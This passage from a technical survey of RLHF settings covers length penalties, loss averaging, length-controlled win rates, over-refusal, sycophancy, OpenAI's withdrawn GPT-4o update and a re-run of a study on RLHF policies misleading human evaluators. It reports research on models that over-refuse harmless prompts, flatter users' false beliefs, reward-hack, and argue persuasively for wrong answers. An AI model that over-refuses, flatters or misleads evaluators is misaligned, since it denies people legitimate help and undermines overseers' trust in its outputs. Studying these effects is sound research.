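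### Length penalties

A length penalty discourages long answers without cutting them off. Singhal and colleagues added this term to the reward:

$$r' = r + \left(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\right)s$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length, $N$ is the intended maximum, and $s$ is a running standard deviation of the rewards, which keeps the penalty in proportion to the reward scale. With this penalty, the reward did not improve during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the answers won only 44 percent of comparisons against standard PPO.

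Other changes shortened WebGPT answers without an explicit length penalty. Answers from standard PPO averaged 230 tokens. Tripling β reduced the average to 120, and those answers won 45 percent of comparisons against standard PPO. Standardizing the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation reduced it to 128, with a 49 percent win rate. But running standardization made answers longer in Fu and colleagues' later experiment. Its effect on length may depend on whether dividing by the standard deviation strengthens or weakens the KL penalty. Whitening can also shorten answers, and DPO has its own forms of length regularization.

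Li and colleagues argue that an additive length penalty lets the policy raise its reward by writing less, even if the answer is bad. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 times the ratio of the answer's length to the group's average length. A correct answer that earns 1 point but is three times the average length scores −0.5. A wrong answer that earns 0 and is half the average length scores −0.25, so training favours the wrong answer. In their experiments, additive penalties of every strength they tried quickly shortened answers and lowered task rewards.

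They instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$r' = r\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,|y|/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=0.5$, the correct answer in the example earns 0.4 and the wrong one still earns 0. On AIME 2024, this method scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885. In an RLHF run with Qwen3-8B, it also kept GRPO's reward gains with shorter answers.

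The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but raw reward model scores can be negative. At $\alpha=0.5$, a score of −2 becomes −1.6 for an answer half the average length but −0.8 for one three times the average length, so the penalty would favor longer answers. A team using a learned reward model needs to make the scores positive first, for example with the sigmoid transformation described earlier.

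### Averaging the loss per answer or per token

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then averages the loss over the answer's tokens before averaging over answers. This divides each token's weight by the length of its answer. If a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer have the same negative advantage, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets.

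*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified a bias in GRPO that comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. The division gives longer wrong answers a weaker penalty per token and shorter correct answers stronger reinforcement. The true policy gradient adds up the contributions of an answer's tokens without dividing by its length, so the paper's method, Dr. GRPO, replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

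Per-token averaging, a common alternative, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table compares the three rules for a group with two correct answers of 100 tokens and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1, and the constant is 2,000.

| Rule | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, wrong | Total, correct | Total, wrong |
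|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | +0.0025 | −0.00025 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Per token | +0.00045 | −0.00045 | +0.09 | −0.91 |
| Constant | +0.000125 | −0.000125 | +0.025 | −0.25 |

Per-answer averaging gives both kinds of answer the same total weight, so it penalizes each token in the long wrong answers very little. Per-token averaging weights every token equally, so the long answers dominate the update. Dividing by a constant keeps the same proportions within a group as per-token averaging, but the size of the update doesn't depend on the length of the other answers.

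Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, while accuracy was similar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by answer length, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that five open-source PPO codebases, including TRL and OpenRLHF, divided the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula does not.

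Later results are mixed:

- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that per-answer averaging left Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers longer than its correct ones. This fits the argument, though harder problems may also lead to longer answers.
- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is "not very significant" in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses one probability ratio for the whole answer.
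- *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected loss and found the same performance trends.
- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO, a GRPO variant with per-token averaging, consistently produced longer answers than GRPO, without necessarily improving accuracy. DAPO changes other parts of GRPO too, so the averaging may not be the only cause.

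These results conflict less than they seem to. Per-token averaging gives long answers more influence, so it discourages length when long answers tend to be wrong and encourages it when they tend to be right.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares per-token and per-answer averaging, with two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Per-token averaging reached higher peak accuracy in three of the four combinations, but per-answer averaging had higher accuracy at the last step in three of the four. Most differences were below two percentage points. The paper's own method averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in it. It had the highest accuracy at the last step in three of the four combinations. It still gives the long wrong answers in the table a low weight per token, but it no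 longer penalizes a token in a long wrong answer less than one in a short wrong answer from the same group.

Advice based on mathematics problems could backfire in RLHF. A reward model that favours length gives long answers positive advantages more often. Per-answer averaging would then weaken the push towards length, while per-token averaging would let long answers dominate the update. Switching to per-token averaging may therefore not shorten answers in preference-based training, so the effect needs to be tested.

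Even descriptions of the rules can be unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the bias that Dr. GRPO removes to per-token averaging and recommends per-answer averaging instead, which reverses the original argument. Published descriptions of defaults also differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues listed the verl library among those that divide by answer length, while Huang, Zeng and colleagues describe its default as per-token averaging. A report should therefore give the formula or the line of code.

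### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still useful. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each band. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the gain that length doesn't explain.

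Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1 before training, and 20 percent of the answers are long. After training, both kinds score 0.1 higher and 80 percent are long. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but only 0.1 of that 0.7-point gain comes from better scores at the same length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
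| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The estimates for WebGPT and Stack are less reliable because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bands. In runs with a stronger KL penalty, the share of the gain not explained by length was 15 percent on WebGPT, 56 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

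They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. An automatic judge compared each policy with the supervised model:

| Win rate against the supervised model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, β = 0 | 53% | 58% | 51% |
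| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward models did little better than the length formula. But the judge was not choosing by length alone. On WebGPT, answers from the policy trained with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won more often than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text.

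Huang and colleagues did a similar check in the 2024 summarization reproduction. They grouped summaries by length relative to the human summary of the same post, and PPO beat the supervised model in every group. GPT-3.5's tendency to favour longer PPO summaries, mentioned earlier, may be a bias, or the longer ones may have been better.

Measuring an answer's length relative to another answer to the same prompt is better than sorting answers into absolute length bands. A supervised model may write long answers mainly to complicated questions, while a trained policy writes them to every question, so absolute bands can compare answers to different kinds of prompts. Bands also need a lot of data. Splitting 500 prompts evenly into ten bands leaves 50 in each, so a win rate near 50 percent within a band has a standard error of about 7 points.

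### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval 2.0 calculates a length-controlled win rate from all the comparisons. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then calculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and the regression attributes 0.5 of log-odds to its longer answers. Subtracting this leaves −0.09, a win rate of about 48 percent.

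The correction can also remove real improvements, since some questions need longer answers. And if one model's answers are nearly always longer, the regression can only extrapolate how the judge would choose between answers of equal length. Reports should therefore give the raw win rate and average length as well.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, show how much this correction can matter. They trained Llama-3-8B against a learned reward model, using the OpenRLHF library's default settings without tuning. Their baseline combined RLOO advantages with PPO's clipping. Their own method, CFPO, replaced the clipped term with

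$$w_tA_t-\frac{|A_t|}{2c}(w_t-1)^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the probability ratio, $A_t$ the advantage and $c$ the clip range. With an advantage of 1 and $c=0.2$, the gradient with respect to the ratio falls to half its initial size at a ratio of 1.1 and reaches zero at 1.2. Beyond that it pulls the ratio back, whereas clipping only removes the gradient.

| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Instruction-following score (IFEval) |
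|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3.52 | 5.22 | 59.59 |
| RLOO with clipping | 18.17 | 7.25 | 47.00 |
| CFPO | 17.08 | 11.26 | 55.64 |
| RLOO with clipping, β = 0 | 16.39 | 8.15 | 44.12 |
| CFPO, β = 0 | 16.08 | 11.55 | 54.20 |

RLOO's answers grew longer as its reward rose, while the length of CFPO's answers stayed stable. The raw win rates differ by about a point or less, but the length-controlled win rates differ by 4.0 points with the default β and 3.4 points without a KL penalty. The instruction-following scores agree with the length-controlled result, which makes it less likely that the gap is just a product of the length-control regression.

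CFPO's raw and length-controlled scores differ by nearly 6 points, although Çağatan and colleagues describe them as consistent. CFPO also benefited from length, though less than RLOO did.

It's less clear that clipping itself causes verbosity. CFPO's reward rose more slowly than RLOO's and its updates were smaller, so the default settings may have optimized the RLOO policy harder. RLOO might have reached a similar length-controlled score with a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint. As with DPO and PPO, settling this would require tuning each method and comparing them at equal KL divergence.

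## How optimization settings affect refusal and flattery

Researchers have measured the effect of many settings on answer length, but rarely on refusals. No published sweep of β appears to report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts. There is good reason to expect an effect, and a few experiments come close to showing one, but most measured differences in refusal come from changes in the training data.

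### Measuring refusal and over-refusal

Developers usually want a model to refuse harmful prompts. Over-refusal, also called false refusal, means refusing a harmless one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, counts a refusal as over-refusal only if it is based on an irrelevant safety concern, so a model that says it can't join a video call is not over-refusing.

Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. Meta wrote 210 of them, including a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". XSTest and OKTest are public sets of the same kind. The choice of prompts greatly affects the result. Llama 2 models trained on all of Meta's safety data falsely refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts but a much larger share of the borderline ones, so a general helpfulness benchmark would miss the problem. The small number of prompts also limits precision. With 210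 prompts, a refusal rate of 20 percent has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

Measured refusal rates also depend on the scoring method. *FalseReject* (2025), a newer test, criticizes the common practice of searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", because this misses subtle refusals. It sorts answers into direct refusals, full compliance and safe partial compliance, in which the model engages with the request but avoids the harmful content. Its "useful safety rate" is the share of harmful prompts that get either a direct refusal or safe partial compliance. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, safely complies in part with 25 and fully complies with 15, its refusal rate is 60 percent but its useful safety rate is 85 percent. Training that replaces flat refusals with explanations could lower the refusal rate without making the model less safe.

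### How stronger optimization spreads refusals

Preference data can teach a reward model to favour refusals. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* explains that for a request the model shouldn't answer, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies. For borderline prompts, developers can reverse the pair. If they include too few reversed pairs, the reward model may score refusals higher on some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

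Suppose the reference policy refuses every borderline prompt 5 percent of the time. On 30 percent of these prompts, the reward model scores refusals 0.2 points above answers, and on the other 70 percent it scores them 0.2 points below. The closed-form optimum then gives these refusal rates:

| β | Prompts where refusals score higher | Prompts where answers score higher | All borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
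| Reference policy | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 0.1% | 22% |

Over-refusal more than quadruples even though the reward model scores answers higher than refusals on average. As β approaches zero, the overall over-refusal rate approaches 30 percent, which is the share of prompts on which refusals score higher. If that share were 3 percent, the overall rate at β = 0.05 would fall to 2.3 percent. Stronger optimization can therefore raise or lower over-refusal, depending on how often the reward model wrongly scores a refusal above an answer.

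A larger β would reduce the spread of unwanted refusals but also weaken the refusals developers want. Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward itself.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning that teaches models to refuse toxic prompts. An update on one prompt also changes the answers to prompts that the network processes similarly, so refusals spread to harmless prompts that look toxic. The trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B models resisted more than 90 percent of attacks but refused over 20 percent of these harmless prompts. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing even normal prompts reached about 10 percent. The choice of checkpoint can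 therefore affect over-refusal, at least in supervised training.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off without training, by changing models' internal activations to make them refuse more and varying the strength of the change. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts both rose. The gap between them was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further. This experiment can't show whether training behaves the same way, but if it does, optimizing harder for refusal eventually makes refusal less selective.

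### Changing the safety data

Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 for two epochs each, using the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between 0 and 100 percent of roughly 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made answers to risky prompts much safer, but it also increased false refusals on both ordinary and borderline prompts. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, so it did not reveal this increase.

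The wording of the safety examples can matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples that contained a statement of refusal, a rationale for refusing, or both. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with XSTest's harmless prompts, so higher is better.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
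| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

With 2,048 statement-only examples, compliance fell to 16 percent. No model in the table complied with more than 6 percent of the harmful prompts, so the extra statement-only examples mostly added over-refusal. If the number of epochs stayed the same, more examples also meant more updates, so some of the decline may come from longer training. The differences between columns are large and don't have this problem.

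These results fit what Lambert calls the accepted practice of reducing over-refusal by changing the training data. But they don't show that the settings are unimportant, because neither comparison varied β or the reward scale.

### Changing one setting

Researchers still run β sweeps, but they tend to measure outcomes other than refusal and flattery. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measured gold reward while varying β for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. Larger values of β kept the policy closer to the reference policy. Summarization gives a model few reasons to refuse, so repeating this sweep with a chat model and XSTest would tell us more about refusal.

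*Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closer by varying the weight of a safety reward. It trains a reward model $r$ on helpfulness labels and a cost model $c$ on harmlessness labels. The simplest way to combine them uses a fixed weight ν:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\nu\,c(x,y)$$

The experiment tested the weight ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Values of 0.5 or less and values of 5 or more overoptimized one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as an adaptive weight.

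Under the formula, a high weight ν could cause over-refusal. Suppose answering a harmless question earns 2 points more for helpfulness than refusing, but the cost model gives the answer 0.5 points more cost. The answer then has the higher total at ν = 2, but the refusal does at ν = 5. However, the comparison measured only helpfulness and harmlessness, and a lower helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses more often.

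Changing ν may also change the effective strength of the KL penalty, so a sweep of ν can vary the strength of optimization as well as the balance between goals. If $r$ and $c$ are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the combined reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\nu^2}$, which is about 1 at ν = 0.01 and 100 at ν = 100. Unless the code rescales the combined reward, the same β gives an effective KL coefficient about 100 times smaller at ν = 100 than at ν = 0.01.

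The adaptive version maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes its objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda\big(c(x,y)-d\big)\right].$$

This λ is the weight on cost and has nothing to do with PPO's λ. It rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the model is safe enough, which prevents training from pushing harmlessness further than necessary. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as

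$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is a moving estimate of how far the cost exceeds the limit and α is a step size. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 0.5, λ rises from 1 to about 1.05, but from 4 to about 4.9. The code also divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so a large λ shifts the balance without making the whole update larger.

An adaptive weight replaces one setting with several, including the limit, the step size and the starting value of λ. Because the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, the policy can offset some harmful answers by refusing harmless questions if the cost model gives refusals a lower cost than harmless answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stricter constraints, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

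There is also some evidence that training for too long can worsen over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning while keeping its final answers safe. The answers stopped getting safer early in training, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful and increased over-refusal.

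The paper attributes the problem to using one KL penalty (β = 0.001) for both harmful and harmless prompts, which made them share a KL budget. Training with a separate β for each group would test that explanation. The unusual reward also makes it hard to generalize from this run to ordinary RLHF.

### Constitutional AI and its reproductions

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaces human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. The model first criticizes and revises its answers to harmful prompts according to written principles, and is then trained on the revisions. Next, a model picks the less harmful of two answers, and those choices are used as the preferences for reinforcement learning.

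Anthropic's researchers found that over-training their 52-billion-parameter models could make them too harsh in response to harmful prompts or lead them to add stock reassurances about the user's worth to most answers. These problems concerned tone more than refusal, since the researchers described the models as virtually never evasive.

Their comparison model, trained with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, is more relevant to refusal. Its harmlessness rating from crowdworkers declined late in training. The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive, which would lower its rating because they had told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The model kept improving on a separate score of absolute harmfulness, based on 64 prompts with 256 answers each. The data and reward model stayed the same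 within the run, so this is evidence about training length. But the researchers inferred the increase in evasiveness rather than measuring it as a refusal rate.

When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its preferences were close to 0 or 100 percent. Leaving them unchanged led to more extreme answers, and limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent gave better results. A 60 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 points, compared with 4.6 for a 99 percent preference. Unless the scores are rescaled later, the limit therefore also makes the KL penalty much stronger relative to the reward.

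Two open reproductions changed the model, the data and the training algorithm at the same time. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) trained Mistral 7B, and *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) trained Llama 3-8B. Both used DPO instead of PPO.

| | Hugging Face | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional fine-tuning data | About 21,300 examples, mixed with general chat data | 10,000 conversations |
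| Preference data | About 21,300 pairs from the constitutional data, plus general preferences | 5,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o |
| Harmful prompts | Avoided undesirable content on 10 of 10; baseline 5 of 10 | Attack success fell from 71% to 42% |
| Helpfulness (MT-Bench) | No evidence of a significant loss | Fell from 6.05 to 5.46 |

Hugging Face's supervised model and the version with DPO added both avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, and on five of ten when a well-known jailbreak prompt told the model to ignore its rules. DPO added no visible safety benefit, but the test had only ten prompts. A model that fails on a quarter of such prompts would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. The test also can't detect over-refusal, because every prompt asks for something undesirable.

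The model card for Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* gives the learning rate, batch size and seed, and reports an average DPO score of −9.87 for the chosen answers. That score is β times the change in an answer's log-probability, so readers need β to tell how far training moved the model. The reported score means a fall of about 99 nats if β is 0.1, but only about 20 nats if β is 0.5.

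Zhang suggests that the model became less helpful because it declined toxic questions, but damaged text generation also seems to have contributed. The average score fell by only 0.22 points on the first turn of a conversation but by 1.00 on the second. The model also kept repeating polite closing sentences, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the fine-tuning data and which looks less like over-refusal. The baseline had gone through neither constitutional stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the fine-tuning data.

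Results also depend on the base model. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Menke and Tan) tested only the self-critique step on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing their safety training. Self-critique greatly reduced harm in the Llama-based models, but the others struggled to recognize harmful answers. Differences between reproductions are therefore weak evidence about the effect of any particular setting.

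### When optimization increases agreement with the user

The evidence on flattery is better because *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) varied the strength of optimization while holding the reward model fixed. The paper defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. Its β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the formulas here write it as 1/β.

Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, the rate of agreement changes by

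$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right).$$

Agreement increases exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the reference policy's agreeing answers than among its other answers. When β is large and optimization is weak, this reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average reward. If the reference policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, training has little variation to amplify.

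Lowering β can first increase sycophancy and then reduce it, because a few very high scores have more influence as β shrinks. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user and all score 1. The other half correct the user, and 90 percent of these score 0 while 10 percent score 3. The optimal policy agrees 55 percent of the time at β = 2, 48 percent at β = 1 and 15 percent at β = 0.5. If the two sets of scores were swapped, agreement would fall first and then rise. Testing a single β can therefore be misleading about the trend.

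Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labelers. The gap depends on the average log-odds that labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Labelers then prefer agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so a reward model that fits these preferences gives corrections the higher average score.

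To test how often public reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a wrong belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

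The next experiment used best-of-n sampling with a separate supervised model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. Only n changed, so this is good evidence that optimization strength changes behaviour in the direction set by the reward. The refusal example shows a similar pattern, with refusals becoming more common on some prompts and less common on others.

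There is less evidence from actual RLHF training. A PPO-trained version of the supervised model was more sycophantic, but the study tested only one such checkpoint and did not train policies at different values of β.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it:

$$\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=0]}\right\}$$

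If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above every correction, the right penalty is 0.2 at any β. But if scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β, so a team that changes β would need to recalculate it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how reward weights can matter in a deployed system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed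 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The thumbs data fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that confirms it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the belief.

A small change in a signal's weight can determine whether training increases or reduces flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.2 points lower than other answers, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 points higher. Flattering answers then score 0.05 points lower overall if the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, but 0.05 points higher if its weight is 0.5. If 10 percent of the reference policy's answers are flattering and β is 0.05, the optimal policy flatters in 4 percent of its answers at the lower weight and 23 percent at the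 higher one.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since said it will add such tests and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weights of reward signals shape a model's behaviour, but its post doesn't give the weights from before or after the update. It also omits the KL coefficient and the length of training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would have been harmless at a lower weight, or whether the same rewards would have caused less flattery in a shorter run.

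## Testing whether a safety finding depends on unreported settings

Besides refusal and flattery, researchers have studied whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators and concluded that ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. Another team later re-ran part of the experiment and found settings in the code that limit what we can conclude from the result.

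### RLHF and misleading arguments

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The policy, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. One reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena.

The second task was programming, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The reward imitated this by giving a program one point if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

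After PPO training, 35 people hired online judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes each. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but the human judgments changed a lot:

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
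| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, probably about 100 per setup. With 100 questions, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to come from the choice of questions.

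The paper also tests whether a few gullible evaluators caused the effect. Error rates rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of evaluators in the three setups, and the increases were statistically significant in each. But these tests measure variation between evaluators, so they can't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally misleading policy.

In another check, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policies for actual correctness. Correctness improved, which they took as a sign that their RLHF code worked. The check shows that PPO could raise a reward, but it couldn't reveal a problem with the original reward signals because it replaced them.

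### Stories cut to 482 tokens

The paper names the library it used for PPO and links to the code, but its implementation appendix gives only dataset sizes and the inputs and outputs at each stage, not the PPO settings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on that code. They published their findings as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first on LessWrong on 1 December 2025 and later as an ICLR blog post.

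They began with the question-answering task and the general reward model, using approximately the original setup. As in the paper, the reward rose while accuracy fell. But the trained policies gave the same letter in about 98 percent of their answers, A in some runs and B in others. The released supervised model already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

This led them to the code that prepared the prompts, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. If a policy answered the remaining 12 percent or so correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 56 percent. PPO therefore had little room to improve accuracy.

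The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so an invented quotation could earn as much reward as a real one. Wen and colleagues had noticed that both the supervised and the trained policy made up evidence, and that evaluators found the trained policy's inventions more convincing. One would expect this when the policy is missing most of the story and the reward model receives none of it.

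The code for the programming task also set tight length limits. Chandna and colleagues estimate that about 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, and the policy's programs had the same limit. Losing reward for programs that run past the limit could push the policy toward compressed code, which is harder for people to check. They did not retrain the programming model, so this explanation is untested.

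### Whether truncation caused the effect

For the corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a longer context, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the policy's original prompt had asked for the answer first. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49 percent before PPO to 72 percent after.

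In a control run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. The results form a two-by-two table with one empty cell:

| | Cut stories | Full stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answer first | Reward rose; accuracy fell slightly, near 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy stayed near 50%, without the original decline | Reward rose; accuracy exceeded 70% |

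The bottom row is good evidence that access to the story matters. With the same prompts, the same model answered most questions correctly when given the full stories and did no better than guessing without them.

The left column counts against the post's stronger claim that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking in the simulated experiment. The control run had the same missing information, yet the original pattern did not return, so something else that changed must have contributed. It could be the model, the prompts or the optimization settings, which also changed because the new model needed a different learning rate, learning-rate schedule and KL coefficient.

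The difference in the left column is also smaller than it looks. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the reward rises while accuracy falls, but in the original experiment accuracy fell only from about 52 percent to about 50. If the reward rose in the control run while accuracy stayed near 50 percent, the policy may still have learned to argue more persuasively for guesses. Only human evaluators could determine whether it did, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

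So the re-run undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced those policies, but it doesn't refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from them. In the question-answering task, the policies usually couldn't learn the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a policy that could learn it would still learn to mislead. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

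### The reply on realism and intent

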